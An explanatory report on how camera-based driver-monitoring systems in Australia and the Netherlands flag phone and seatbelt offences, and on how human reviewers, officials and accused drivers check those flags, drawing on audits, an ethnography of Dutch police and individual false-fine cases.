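# What an automatic driver-monitoring system should report to the people who check it

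## How a camera's accusation reaches a human checker

Automatic driver-monitoring systems use cameras and image-recognition software to pick out drivers who seem to be breaking a traffic rule, most often by holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt. Road authorities and police forces run them from trailers, vans, bridges and gantries. In programmes in Australia and Britain, a person checks the software's findings before a penalty is issued. This reviewer may be a police officer, an official or a contractor's employee, and works from an evidence package containing the images, the number plate, the time and place, and anything else the system provides.

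On 1 March 2024 a man named Anthony drove through Brisbane with his phone in a suction mount on the windscreen, which Queensland law allows. A camera photographed him, and software marked the pictures as a possible offence. The Queensland Revenue Office, whose authorised staff assess such pictures, fined him A$1,161 and gave him four demerit points for having the phone on his lap. Both photographs on the notice showed the phone in its mount, as Mulach reported in *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong?* Anthony did not know he could email the office to ask for a review, and expected to have to go to court. The office withdrew the fine after the journalist took up the case.

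Other places use much the same sequence of camera, model, reviewer, fine and appeal, though some add more reviewers. The process in the Australian state of Victoria is unusually well documented because the Victorian Auditor-General's Office audited it in *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026). Software on the camera trailer scans every passing vehicle and deletes images that seem to show no offence. An employee of the contractor, Jenoptik, first reviews the rest. A team leader then confirms that the camera was in the right place, and two more employees judge each image independently. If they disagree, a team leader decides. Doubtful cases can go to the police, who make the final decision on every fine. A driver who disputes the fine can go to court.

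### From picture to flag

A computer stores a black-and-white photograph as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. An image model uses a long series of calculations to turn this grid into a confidence score, which measures how strongly the picture resembles the offence. Engineers collect pictures that people have labelled "phone" or "no phone", and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until the "phone" pictures score high and the others score low.

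A US patent, *Infringement detection method, device and system* (2023), describes how to detect phone use in pictures from a roadside camera. The software finds the driver by detecting a steering wheel with a person behind it, then crops the picture to the driver and the area within reach. It stretches the contrast so that the darkest point becomes pure black and the brightest becomes pure white. A model then scores the processed image from 0% (very unlikely to show phone use) to 100% (very likely).

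The system flags an image as a possible offence and sends it on for review if its score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more offenders but also produces more false positives, which are flags where no offence took place. Under the patent, the client chooses the threshold. A typical setting sends 10% of images for manual review and misses 5% of offences. At that setting, a flag means only that the car's score was in the highest 10% of the traffic.

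The model may also have learned to recognise something other than what the law forbids. In *Identification of Driver Phone Usage Violations via State-of-the-Art Object Detection with Tracking*, Carrell and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) built a detector that finds the windscreen and then searches the driver's side for a phone. They labelled their training pictures "phone", but noted that the detector mostly picked up the various shapes of a hand holding one. A hand holding something else of that size could plausibly score well too. Jenoptik gave Victoria's auditors a picture of a wallet as an example of an object that can be mistaken for a phone.

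Their detector reached an average precision (a summary of accuracy across strict and lax thresholds) of about 96% with good cameras and 74% with a cheap one, which also seemed to give more false positives. But all 216 test images showed volunteers posing as drivers using a phone, so the test could not measure how often the detector would flag drivers who weren't using a phone, who make up nearly all real traffic.

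### Why a good detector still needs a human check

A detector's precision is the share of its flags that are real offences. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all observed drivers who are committing the offence. In an invented example, a camera observes 1,000,000 drivers, and 1% of them, or 10,000, are breaking the rule. The detector catches 95% of offenders and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, so it produces 9,500 true flags and, from the 990,000 law-abiding drivers, 19,800 false ones. About 32% of the 29,300 flags are right, so a driver whose picture reaches the reviewer is more likely innocent than guilty.

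In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of offenders caught and *f* the share of innocent drivers wrongly flagged, then

precision = *bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Real base rates fall on both sides of 1%. University of Adelaide researchers watched moving traffic at four places in 2021 and saw 2.5% of drivers using phones illegally, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a South Australian government page from Think Road Safety. In New South Wales, cameras caught one vehicle in 1,200 for phone use in 2025, down from as many as one in 400 when enforcement began, according to Shepparton News, which cited the state transport agency. With these figures as base rates, the same invented detector would perform as follows.

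| Drivers offending | True flags per million cars | False flags per million cars | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 23,750 | 19,500 | 55% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,200 | 792 | 19,983 | 4% |

So if the cameras deter offences, a larger share of their flags will be wrong, even though the software is no worse. The bottom row is also close to what happens in practice. In Victoria, the software passed 147 of every 1,000 vehicles to human review and 6 of those ended in a fine, again about 4%. Reviewers there also reject unclear images, though, and some of those may show real offences.

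Carrell and Atapour-Abarghouei wanted a system with no human step, since checking by hand is costly, and suggested raising the threshold to cut false positives. That would be hard to achieve. If 1% of drivers are offending and the hypothetical detector still catches 95% of them, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent driver in 10,000 for 99% of its flags to be right. It currently flags about two hundred times that many. A stricter threshold on the same model would normally let more offenders through.

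Reviewers can remove most false flags if they check each one carefully, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make them less careful. If a reviewer wrongly confirms one in a hundred of the 19,800 false flags, 198 innocent drivers face a fine. A second reviewer with the same error rate who judges independently would cut that number to about two, but one who simply follows the first would leave it near 198. Automation bias may explain how Anthony's fine passed review, but Mulach found no stated reason for the mistake, and haste or a misread photograph would explain it equally well.

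### Four people who may check

The reviewer at a screen has the narrowest task, judging whether the picture shows the act. In the patent's design, this reviewer chooses among four answers: on the phone, not on the phone, uncertain, or other. The camera company Acusensus, on its page *United Kingdom*, describes a first reviewer who sees only a crop around the suspected offence, without the number plate or anything that identifies the make of car. A second person sees the full images, and the case goes forward only if both agree. Neither can question the driver or look at the object from another side.

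These people review the images after the car has passed, and Jenoptik has ten business days to send verified images to the police. The time pressure comes from the number of vehicles they have to review. Victoria's cameras photographed 31.4 million vehicles between July 2023 and September 2025, so the share that the software sends for review is roughly 5,600 vehicles a day. If each took ten seconds, an illustrative figure, the first look alone would take more than fifteen hours of work a day.

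An officer at the roadside has to decide whether to stop a particular car before it has gone past. Moore (2025), in *Using Technology to Improve Distracted Driving Enforcement*, describes how his police department in Minnesota does this with Acusensus equipment. The officer's device receives pictures from several angles, infrared images of the occupants and the front plate, and a colour photograph of the vehicle. At 100 km/h a car covers a kilometre in 36 seconds, so an officer waiting a kilometre past the camera has about half a minute. In joint operations one officer verifies the offence and calls out a description to the others, who act on that officer's reading of the picture. But a roadside officer, unlike someone at a desk, can look into the car and talk to the driver.

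The official who decides on the fine must judge what the image shows, whether that conduct broke the rule in that place, and whether the evidence is good enough to defend. In Victoria, police staff make this decision. Those who are unsure can ask a supervisor and wait for an answer, because the car has already gone. The police also bear the cost and risk of any court case, which VAGO regards as an incentive to be accurate. The official can use registration records and the record of the camera session, but still has no account from the driver.

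That account comes only from the fourth checker, the accused driver, who has to choose between paying and disputing the fine. South Australia lets the recipient view a photograph online, seek a review, name another driver or choose to go to court. The driver usually has weeks rather than seconds to decide, though Anthony's payment was due within a month of the alleged offence. Drivers also know things that no camera records, such as what the object was. QLS Proctor's *Motorist wins court challenge over mobile phone infringement* (2022) describes how a Queensland camera photographed Konrad Gallaher with what looked like an iPhone in his hand. Nobody disputed the photograph, but examining it further could not have settled whether the object was a phone. Gallaher brought the device to court and testified that it was an old iPod that had no SIM card and only played music. The magistrate could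 not be satisfied that it was a mobile phone and found him not guilty.

The court noted that people seldom challenge such notices, but those who do may have good grounds. Western Australia's road safety minister said the state had approved 60% of appeals against its AI camera fines (Cardinal, 2026, *'Unreliable': AI Road Camera Case Thrown Out by Aussie Court*). People with a strong case are presumably more likely to appeal, so the figure is a poor guide to fines in general, but it suggests that errors get past the earlier checks.

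### What the system can hand over

The raw evidence, meaning the photographs or video as the camera took them, comes first. The Victorian Government's *Distracted driver and seatbelt detection cameras* lists three images that come with a fine in Victoria: the number plate, the cabin from the front, and the cabin from above. The view from above matters because a phone on the lap may be invisible from the front. Processing can change what a reviewer sees. The patent's crops have stretched contrast, whereas Moore's department receives unenhanced, unzoomed high-resolution photographs by email.

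The machine's verdict is the offence it flags, such as "phone in hand". Even when the screen does not show the verdict, reviewers know that the machine flagged an offence, because they receive only flagged images. A confidence score shows how strongly the model favoured that verdict. A score of 90% does not necessarily mean that nine in ten such flags are right. That depends on calibration, which is how closely the scores match the share of flags that are right. The system described in the patent stores the scores in a signed incident file with the images, location and vehicle details.

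An explanation is information on why the system flagged this image. The simplest is where in the picture the system found the phone. Some detectors report this position, and the patent provides for sending it with the crop. If the software picked out a phone in a windscreen mount, a box around it would have shown Anthony's reviewer the mistake at once. Saliency maps are more elaborate explanations that colour the parts of an image that most affected the output.

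Information on image quality helps the checker judge how far to rely on the picture. Glare, darkness, a low camera angle or poor resolution can hide the object. According to the patent, images need at least 5 megapixels, and ordinary video resolution is insufficient. Jenoptik's staff can reject "low-confidence images", the programme's term for images in which they cannot tell whether the driver is holding a device or something else. "Confidence" here means the reviewer's confidence, not the model's score.

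Whether a photograph shows an offence depends on the local rule. In 2026 a Queensland driver, Krista Campbell, objected online to a fine of A$1,251, saying that her phone had lain face-down on her lap while both hands were on the wheel. IBTimes UK's *Woman Had Phone Face-Down on Her Lap While Driving* points out that Queensland forbids resting a phone on any part of the body, while most American states target holding or using one. In Britain, as the law firm B P Collins notes in *AI Traffic Cameras Become Central To Broader Road Safety Plans*, a driver can ask whether the image proves "holding and using", and whether the device could send or receive data. Gallaher's defence might well fail in Victoria, whose list of forbidden portable devices includes media players. A reviewer or driver who sees the picture without the wording of the rule may judge it by the wrong test.

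Equipment records show whether the system was working and whether anyone has since altered the evidence. Operators in Victoria take test shots and check the trailer before and after each session, according to the Victorian Government's *Road safety camera testing, certification and maintenance*. Acusensus stamps each image with the time and GPS position and computes a checksum, a number that can reveal a later change to the file. The records should also include the software version, since a new version may flag different drivers. Victoria's justice department approved a software change in March 2024 and Jenoptik tried it on two cameras, but the department had no record of what happened after May. VAGO found that the department could not be certain which software its cameras were running until it approved another version in December 2025.

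## The Dutch police phone camera: what the officer sees on the screen

MONOcam is a portable camera system that the Dutch traffic police use to find drivers holding a phone. The police developed most of it themselves, and by July 2021 every traffic unit in the country had it. According to *Dutch Police Throw In MONOcam Against Driver Distraction*, a page from ROADPOL, the European network of traffic police, Dutch law requires the police to show only that the driver was holding a mobile electronic device, whatever the driver was doing with it. The reviewer therefore has a fairly narrow question to answer.

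Much of what is publicly known about how officers answer that question comes from Isabelle Donatz-Fest, who studied the police for a doctorate at Utrecht University. For *Values? Camera? Action!* (2024), an ethnography in the journal *Policing and Society*, she spent more than 120 hours observing MONOcam at 10 of the 11 teams that use it, between November 2021 and September 2022. She sat in the vans, watched officers judge pictures and asked them to explain their decisions. Her study uses invented names for the officers. It shows how mistakes can get through, but she did not measure how often the officers were wrong.

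### From the overpass to the fine

An officer sets the camera on a tripod, often on a motorway overpass, and points it at the oncoming traffic. Setup takes at most 15 minutes. A 50-metre cable connects the camera to a laptop in a police vehicle, where the officer sits for the rest of the session, alone or with a colleague, depending on the team. The camera takes eight photographs a second.

Five deep-learning models process the photographs. According to the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government website that describes algorithms in public use, the software first finds a number plate, reads it and works out which country the vehicle comes from. It then finds the windscreen above that plate, keeps only the driver's side and searches it for hands, mobile devices and phone holders. If it detects a hand containing a device that is not in a holder, it saves the photographs as a possible offence.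 The search for holders is meant to prevent the kind of mistake that led to Anthony's fine in Brisbane, where the phone was in its mount.

The developers also tried to teach the software about harmless objects. According to AutoRAI's *Zo werken de slimme smartphone-'flitspalen' van de politie*, an early article in the Dutch motoring press, their training pictures included people eating a banana at the wheel, which is legal. They collected pictures in different kinds of weather, and when the Covid pandemic began they tested the models on drivers wearing face masks.

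The laptop screen has four parts. The top left shows live video, and the top right shows the car the camera has just photographed. The bottom right shows a picture of every passing vehicle, so that the officer can judge the image quality and adjust the camera. The bottom left lists "potential hits", MONOcam's term for flags. Clicking on a hit opens its evidence package, which contains a photograph of the driver, a photograph of the number plate, and the software's reading of the plate.

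The officer then has to decide whether the photograph shows an offence and whether the software has read the plate correctly. If the officer rejects the flag, the software deletes the photograph. If the officer accepts the flag, the photograph stays on the list as a confirmed hit. The officer must work through the whole list before closing the program.

Confirmed hits go to DigiBon, the program in which the police write their reports. The first officer assigns each hit by hand to a colleague, which takes at least seven mouse clicks. The colleague then looks at the picture and can reject the hit. This four-eyes check ensures that two people confirm each offence. If both agree, the first officer completes a report, most of which DigiBon fills in automatically, and sends it to the Central Judicial Collection Agency (CJIB). The agency, which is separate from the police, sends the fine to the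 vehicle's registered owner.

On 4 June 2024 an officer ran the camera beside the A2 motorway at Boxtel for four hours and 19 minutes. According to the police log of that session, *Mutatierapport* (2024), 9,203 vehicles passed and 42 drivers committed an offence, or about one in 219. Another *Mutatierapport* (2024) covers an afternoon on a street in Eindhoven, where 615 vehicles passed and there were 10 offences, or about one in 62.

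The form has a line for vehicles and a line for offences, but none for flags that the officer rejected, so the software's precision can't be calculated from the logs. If the software had wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent drivers at both places, the officer at Boxtel would have seen about 92 false flags and 42 true ones, and the officer in Eindhoven about 6 false and 10 true. The logs would look the same if there had been no false flags. Deleting rejected photographs protects the drivers in them, but the police could still keep a count of rejections.

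### No score and no reason

Neither the register's entry on MONOcam nor Donatz-Fest's description of the screen mentions a confidence score or an explanation for the officer. Donatz-Fest writes that the models work out of the officer's sight. Both descriptions are summaries and may omit details, but neither indicates that the officer learns anything about a flag except that the software raised it.

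Not showing a score such as "97%" beside each picture has some merit, because the officer cannot rely on a number they never see. But the review is still not blind, because the list holds only flagged pictures and the officer therefore knows the machine's verdict before judging the evidence.

The software also produces information that would be more useful than a score. To flag a picture, it must detect a hand and a device in a particular part of the picture, and no holder around the device. A box drawn around that spot would reveal some mistakes, such as the windscreen wipers that the software sometimes labelled as phones in rain. But the box could also persuade an officer that a shadow in the right place was a phone. Experiments with Dutch police staff, described in a later section, give some evidence of how such aids affect people's judgment.

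### "When in doubt, throw it out"

Officers do have written criteria for a hit. While testing the system, the developers met the Public Prosecution Service to settle what should count, and put the results into KIOSK, an interactive manual inside the software. The criteria include how many finger segments should be visible, and tell officers to look for a logo on the back of the phone. Two officers can check points like these in the same picture and compare answers. Even so, Donatz-Fest found that the criteria left a lot of room for interpretation.

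Almost every officer she watched used some version of "when in doubt, throw it out". They took the decision seriously and wanted to fine only drivers who were certainly offending. But they differed greatly in what they counted as doubt. Some were very strict, while others approved pictures in which the "phone" could just as well have been a pen.

In one session an experienced officer, Jarno, sat with Johan, who had recently learned the system. One picture clearly showed a hand, but the phone was hard to make out. Jarno called it a hit because of the driver's posture and gaze. Johan objected that very little of the hand was showing, not even a whole finger. Jarno gave way, and they deleted the picture. If Jarno had been working alone, he might well have confirmed it. Posture and gaze are reasonable evidence that a driver is distracted, but the law forbids holding a device, and they are weaker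 evidence of that because a driver looking down at a coffee stain would sit in much the same way.

Training explains some of the variation. Only one "ambassador" in each team received formal training, and the ambassadors taught everyone else. At least two teams appointed new ambassadors during the fieldwork without new training sessions. Some officers used the camera almost daily in spring and summer, others only a few days a month, and the occasional users had more trouble remembering the details.

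The second officer's check could even out these differences, but that officer sees only pictures that a colleague has already confirmed. Although the design calls for two independent judgments, in practice the two officers sometimes discussed a picture until they agreed. Some officers forwarded ambiguous pictures to have that discussion. Some teams also marked pictures that showed no offence as hits so that colleagues could learn from them.

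Donatz-Fest regards these habits as attempts to build a common standard, and over months they may well do so. They also put the driver in the picture at a disadvantage, because the second check is no longer independent. But a second officer who knows that colleagues send on doubtful pictures has a reason to examine each one closely. The study does not include the share of pictures that second officers rejected, which would help show which effect was larger.

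Officers checked the number plates much less carefully than the phones. An officer called William was looking at an obvious false positive when he noticed that something was stuck in front of the plate and that the software had read a 1 as a 2. He said he usually checked all the plates before closing the program, then realised he had not checked any of the others that day. He went back through the list and found them all correct. "That really makes you lazy", he said, and joked that it was good the camera sometimes made mistakes, because you had to keep paying attention.

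His joke fits what is known about automation bias. Officers kept checking the phone detector because they repeatedly saw it go wrong, but they stopped checking the plate reader because it was nearly always right. Yet a misread plate can send the fine to someone who was nowhere near the camera. Officers could have caught the mistake by comparing the photograph of the plate with the software's reading, since both were on the screen.

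### Glass, sun and rain

To judge a photograph, the officer also needs a usable picture through the windscreen, which is reflective and moving at high speed. On some cars the glass looked blue, purple or orange in the photographs. An officer told Donatz-Fest that this came from a heat-treated coating common on expensive brands. The colour often hid the driver, and officers frequently could not see enough to issue a fine even when the driver was probably using a phone.

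Weather had a similar effect. Sunlight from the wrong direction caused reflections or dark images, and too little light made images grainy. The teams that Donatz-Fest joined depended heavily on the sun, although AutoRAI's article had said that infrared would let the camera catch drivers in the dark. Rain disturbed the autofocus and caused the false flags from wipers. Many officers stayed in if the forecast was poor, and the system went unused for a large part of the year.

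As long as officers discard unclear pictures, bad glass and bad weather mostly result in offenders escaping fines. This is still unfair, because a driver's chance of a fine then depends partly on the make of car. Donatz-Fest could not say how common the coatings were and advised the police to count them. The police set up a MONOcam to do this, and early results from a small dataset suggested that coated windscreens appeared in more brands than she had expected.

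### What else officers did with the pictures

Sessions were long and dull, and the most interesting thing in the van was the stream of passing drivers at the bottom right of the screen. Officers made a game of spotting people who sang, danced, picked their noses or raised a middle finger at the camera. One officer, Aad, recognised his aunt. His colleagues would drive past to pull faces, and he had photographed the screen with his own phone. In another case an officer noticed a driver who resembled a colleague and sent that colleague the picture over WhatsApp. The driver had done nothing wrong, and the software was supposed to delete such pictures at once.

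Donatz-Fest thought the amusement might help officers stay alert. She was more concerned about pictures leaving the secure system and about officers using them for purposes that nobody had discussed. Aad once clicked on a flag that showed a driver holding up both middle fingers, which was plainly not a phone offence. He looked up the plate on his phone anyway and found that the car had no insurance. He wrote a ticket for that, using the MONOcam photograph as proof that the car had been on the road. He then checked whether the driver was the owner and looked at police photographs of a man who lived at the owner's address before clicking "no hit".

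A detective telephoned an officer called Huub to ask for a picture. A car linked to a firearm incident had received a MONOcam fine, and the detective wanted to know whether the driver was a man or a woman. Huub could not open the picture because he had not worked on that case, so he suggested calling back when colleagues who had worked on it were on duty. Utrecht University's *How the Dutch police aim to use algorithms responsibly* retells this episode as an example of a hard choice, because the officer could help solve a crime, but the police had not built the camera for that kind of crime.

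The police changed the system after Donatz-Fest gave them her findings. Pictures of drivers who are not suspected of anything now stay on the screen for three seconds, instead of until the next vehicle passes, which could take a long time on a quiet road. Three seconds is long enough for officers to check the focus but makes it difficult to photograph the screen. Officers must also accept a notice at start-up that they are working with police data and that misuse is illegal. Team chiefs received a reminder of what the software is for.

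To deal with the differing standards, the police began inviting key users to joint sessions, aiming for at least four a year, and looked into further training. At one session they stressed the four-eyes check and reminded officers that KIOSK contains detailed criteria. Donatz-Fest lists no change that gives the officer a score or an explanation, or that hides the first officer's decision from the second.

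### How drivers came to see the photograph

The designers planned from the start to let accused drivers see their photographs online, as drivers already could for speed cameras. They expected this to work in 2019, but MONOcam went into national use in July 2021 without it, and drivers had no online access until 28 March 2023. The online portal did not belong to the police, and a member of the design team blamed the delay on politics between the organisations involved.

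During those twenty months, people who wanted to see the evidence had to ask the police, and their requests went to the officers who had operated the camera. To protect privacy, only the two officers linked to a fine could open its photograph, so what a driver got depended on who those officers were.

Menno took the trouble to help a driver who was waiting by appointment at a police station in another province. He telephoned the station from the van, looked up the colleague at the desk in the police address book, and emailed the picture. The colleague checked the driver's identity before showing it, and the driver accepted the fine. Menno thought this saved the work of a formal appeal, although it meant taking the picture out of the secure system.

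Jarno told drivers to file a formal objection, because he knew of no other proper way for them to find out whether they had grounds for one. He would also describe the picture over the telephone, and sometimes that was enough. He disliked the arrangement because an objection could take up to a year. People often failed to pay while they waited, he said, and the fine grew until some of them were in serious debt.

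The portal largely solved that problem for private individuals, but it has limits. *Voorwaarden voor het tonen van foto's en documenten in het Digitaal Loket* (2025) contains CJIB's general terms for showing evidence online, which are not specific to MONOcam. The terms make the enforcing body, such as the police, responsible for the content of each photograph. CJIB displays what it receives without assessing it, and checks samples only after the people concerned can already see the pictures. Drivers must take questions about what a photograph shows to the enforcing body. If the fine is in a company's name, the photograph does not appear online automatically, and a representative must first request it with a form.

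### Tim Hanssen's hand

In October 2023 a camera photographed Tim Hanssen on the A2 near Weert. Most English-language reports spell his name Hansen, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 860*. Early in November he received a fine of €380, plus €9 in costs, for holding a mobile device. The portal had been open for seven months by then, so he could look up the picture.

A closer look at the picture shows that Hanssen's hand is empty, though at first glance he seems to be making a phone call, according to an Oddity Central article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Hanssen said he had been scratching his head. The Jerusalem Post's *AI falsely accuses, fines artificial intelligence expert of using phone while driving* (2024) described the picture as clearly showing him doing so. Journalists who already knew his explanation had an easier task than the officers, who saw the picture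 in a list of suspected phone users.

Hanssen, who works with image-analysis software, suggested that the training pictures caused the flag. They probably included many people with a phone at their ear and few with an empty hand there, so a model trained on them could learn to flag any hand near the ear. He could not test MONOcam to find out. Official accounts of the system differ. The Algorithm Register describes a search for a device in a hand, which should not flag an empty one, whereas ROADPOL's page says that the camera reacts to a suspicious arm position, which is close to what Hanssen suspected. Pictures of people eating bananas would not have helped the model much, because they don't show an empty hand near the ear.

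His theory explains only the software's mistake. MONOcam's procedure requires two officers to confirm every fine, and if Hanssen's account is right, both of them were wrong as well. No published report gives their reasons. The most likely explanation is that both officers were looking at the same misleading picture. Two people tend to make the same mistake when they see the same misleading evidence, even if they never speak to each other. A hand at the ear is also the sort of posture that Jarno was willing to count.

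Other features of the process could have added to this. The first officer knew that the software had flagged the picture, and the second knew that a colleague had confirmed it. Either may have been tired or in a hurry. The written criteria might have protected Hanssen if an officer had insisted on seeing part of the phone. But fingers are also visible on an empty hand, and many real phones presumably show no logo from the front of the car. Donatz-Fest describes a screen that shows the officer one photograph of the driver. The camera takes eight a second, so one possible remedy is to show another frame from a slightly different distance, which might have revealed the palm.

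Hanssen contested the fine and expected to win, but faced a wait of up to 26 weeks for a decision. The outcome does not seem to be public, so his case remains a plausible false positive that rests on his own account and a photograph that seems to support him. The portal gave him what he needed to object, but it did not show what the software had detected or which of the written criteria the officers thought the picture met.

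### Cameras without an officer in the van

MONOcam needs somebody to set it up and watch over it, which limits how many drivers it can catch. The Public Prosecution Service has since bought 50 cameras that work without an operator. They can run around the clock, as Jacobs reports in *The Netherlands to roll out cameras that detect mobile phone use*. The Dutch name is *focusflitser*, roughly "focus camera". They are easy to move and rotate among sites across the country, though people often think of them as fixed cameras.

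Security Management's *Focusflitser vergroot pakkans bellen en appen achter het stuur* (2025) reports that the minister of justice installed the first phone camera in The Hague on 10 February 2025 and that the service expected to issue fines from April. Fines began on 19 May, after a test period. When the camera detects a phone in the driver's hand, it sends the picture straight to CJIB. An official there with limited investigative powers judges the picture, according to Security Management's *Eerste actieve focusflitser moet afleiding achter het stuur voorkomen*, whose text the prosecution service supplied. If the official agrees that the driver is holding a phone, the registered owner receives a €430 fine.

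These descriptions mention one official and no second check. CJIB may have further controls that a press release would leave out, but the published descriptions suggest that the four-eyes rule for MONOcam does not apply here. The official also has less information than an officer in the van, who can see the weather and the traffic and can adjust the camera when the pictures deteriorate. However, someone who does this work every day may become more consistent than an officer who uses MONOcam a few days a month.

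The new cameras soon produced more fines than the older methods. Dutch authorities issued 248,020 fines for holding a device in 2025, up from 165,408 the year before, and the focusflitsers accounted for just over 73,000 of them, according to Security Management's *Meer boetes voor de meeste verkeersovertredingen in 2025*. Those totals include cyclists. In the first four months of 2026, the focusflitsers produced 79,014 of 134,752 such fines, or nearly three in five, according to Security Management's *Meer verkeersovertredingen geconstateerd voor gevaarlijk rijgedrag* (2026). That is about 660 fines a day, and the officials must look at more pictures than that, because the published totals leave out the flags they reject.

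In July 2025, when both kinds of camera were in use, a woman named Floortje found a fine for phone use in 's-Hertogenbosch. PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* (2025) reports that she was driving home from the dentist after having a wisdom tooth removed, and that she said she was holding an ice pack against her cheek. It is not clear which kind of camera took the picture. PhoneArena's *Phone camera confusion leads to a hefty fine for this driver* reports that the fine, €439 with costs, was in her boyfriend's name because she had borrowed his car, and that she set out to challenge it.

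Her case is harder for a reviewer than Hanssen's because she was holding a flat object. An officer who stopped her at the roadside could have asked to see it. On a day Donatz-Fest spent with both methods, 22 officers stopping cars caught 29 offenders, while one officer with MONOcam recorded 14. The camera was far more productive per officer, but none of those 14 drivers had a chance to show anyone what they were holding.

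## Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras: three rounds of human review

The Dutch police logs leave out the flags that officers reject. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) includes those figures for Queensland, where the cameras look for seatbelt offences as well as phones. In 2024, the state had nine portable cameras and fixed cameras covering 12 lanes. The software made 208.4 million assessments that year and sent 2.7 million of them to reviewers at Acusensus, the company that supplies the cameras. The reviewers passed 137,000 on to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two officials check each case. The office issued 114,000 fines.

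### How many flags survive each check

| Who decides | Cases in | Cases passed on | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 208.4 million | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Company reviewer | 2.7 million | 137,000 | 5% |
| Two revenue officials | 137,000 | 114,000 | 83% |

The company's reviewers rejected about 19 of every 20 flags, or some 2.56 million in the year, and the officials rejected another 23,000. About 4% of the software's flags ended in a fine, almost the same share as in Victoria. The low share is partly deliberate, as the auditors explain that sending so many images to the company lets people check more of the software's decisions while its accuracy improves.

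A flag is therefore weak evidence on its own, and innocent drivers depend mostly on the company's staff to reject false flags. Drivers may not know this. The Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras* describes suspicious images going from the software to the revenue office, without mentioning the company's reviewers.

The company had about 7,400 images a day to judge, and the revenue office had about 370. Company reviewers nearly always answer no and officials usually answer yes, which may affect how closely each group looks. A later section covers experiments on this question.

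The 83% measures how often the officials agreed with the company, not how often either was right. Suppose that 2.56 million flags were false and the company's staff wrongly passed one in 500 of them. The revenue office would then receive about 5,100 cases against innocent drivers. If the officials caught nine in ten of these cases, about 510 innocent drivers would be fined, and if they caught half, about 2,560 would. Both outcomes are consistent with the published totals.

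The totals also don't show how many offences the software missed. It deletes images in which it finds nothing suspicious, so nobody can later find the phones it overlooked among the other 205.7 million assessments. As in Victoria, reviewers may also reject real offences because the pictures are unclear, and the revenue office keeps records of cases in which an offence occurred but staff rejected it for some other reason. The software's precision may therefore be somewhat higher than 5%.

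The software can also assess one vehicle twice, checking the same photograph once for a phone and once for a seatbelt. About one assessment in 1,830 led to a fine. If every vehicle had been assessed twice, that would be about one vehicle in 910. The actual rate per vehicle depends on how many were assessed twice, so the totals are a poor guide to how common the offences are.

The 114,000 fines include those that the office later withdrew, and the audit report does not give how many there were. Anthony's fine for the phone in his windscreen mount dates from March 2024, so it presumably counts as one that passed every check.

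### Why the first reviewer sees less

Queensland's cameras, like Victoria's, photograph the number plate, the driver from the front and the driver's lap from above. They use an infrared flash (Brown and Raj, 2026, *Harnessing AI*). The software runs inside the camera. When it flags an image, it also produces a close-up from which nobody should be able to identify the vehicle.

This close-up is for the company's reviewer. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment Report and Independent Review* (2022), by the consultancy IIS Partners, says the cropping protects privacy and helps prevent bias. The reviewers work for a contractor and look into the cars of people who have mostly done nothing wrong, and without a number plate they cannot easily identify those people. The reviewers' yes-or-no answers also help train the software, and the report lists removing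 identifying details among the steps that keep bias out of that training.

Cropping can remove surroundings that sometimes explain the object. A close-up that cut off a phone holder, for example, could make a phone in its holder look hand-held. The review process favours the accused driver when a close-up is misleading. If the company's reviewer passed the image of the phone in its holder, the officials could still correct the mistake from the full picture. But if a close-up made a real offence look doubtful and the reviewer rejected it, nobody could correct the mistake, because the company deletes rejected images.

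The officials see much more. According to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024), their computer system shows images that include the number plate and the people in the car, and fills in details from the vehicle registry. They can also look up seatbelt exemptions and the registered owner. The 2022 assessment adds the time, place, speed and direction of travel. Its list of the data the programme handles does not include a confidence score.

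Queensland law requires an authorised person to decide on the offence before the state issues a fine. When the consultants visited in late 2021, one official made this decision and a second checked it for quality assurance. The second official therefore presumably knew the first one's answer, as the second Dutch officer does. The first official knew that the software and a company reviewer had both flagged the image as suspicious.

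The officials also discussed difficult images constantly, and told the consultants that these conversations were vital to their work. For a while the department split them between two floors of an open-plan office, so they began sending each other images through Microsoft Teams, outside the secure system. They stopped as soon as the consultants pointed out the risk, and the department deleted the images. The team has since moved to a space of its own. A button in the review system for asking a colleague would have met the same need, and could have recorded which images caused doubt and how the officials resolved it.

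### What the weekly audits test

Every week the transport department checks whether the software's results agree with human assessments and meet an accuracy standard in the company's contract. Tony Guerrero, a director at the audit office, told members of parliament that the results are then used to train the model, according to the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025). The revenue office sends comments on the software to the department, which forwards them to the company. The department also regularly audits the company's human reviewers.

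The weekly comparison can reveal software mistakes that a person would notice, but it is less useful for mistakes that people and software share. If sunlight hides a seatbelt, a reviewer may wrongly agree with the software that the passenger is not wearing one, and the audit would count the software's answer as correct. Training on that answer would teach the model to make the same mistake more often.

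Speed cameras have a better test. Brown and Raj point out that technicians check them against vehicles travelling at known speeds, and that every camera has a calibration certificate. In an equivalent test for seatbelts, testers would drive past the camera with passengers whose belts they had already checked, varying the passengers' clothes and the time of day, and count the mistakes. Brown and Raj found no public figures for false positives or missed offences from such a test, and want longer trials in Australian conditions.

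The evidence on the officials has a similar gap. In 2022 the consultants recommended a long-term study of how accurate the second official's decisions were, with published results. In 2024 they reported that quality checks were in place but that nobody had done the study. They cited figures from New South Wales, where reported errors began at 4% and later fell below 1%. That rate counts only mistakes revealed by drivers' declarations or successful challenges, so it misses wrong fines that drivers paid without complaint.

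### What the auditors criticised

The audit office examined how the department managed the risks of using the cameras, and concluded that in some respects it was not managing them effectively. The audit office did not test the cameras' accuracy itself. Since September 2024 the state's AI policy had required a full ethical risk assessment, which covers issues such as fairness, reliability and people's ability to challenge a decision. A year later the department had not completed one for the cameras. Its earlier assessments had dealt mainly with privacy. It also had no central list of the AI systems it was using.

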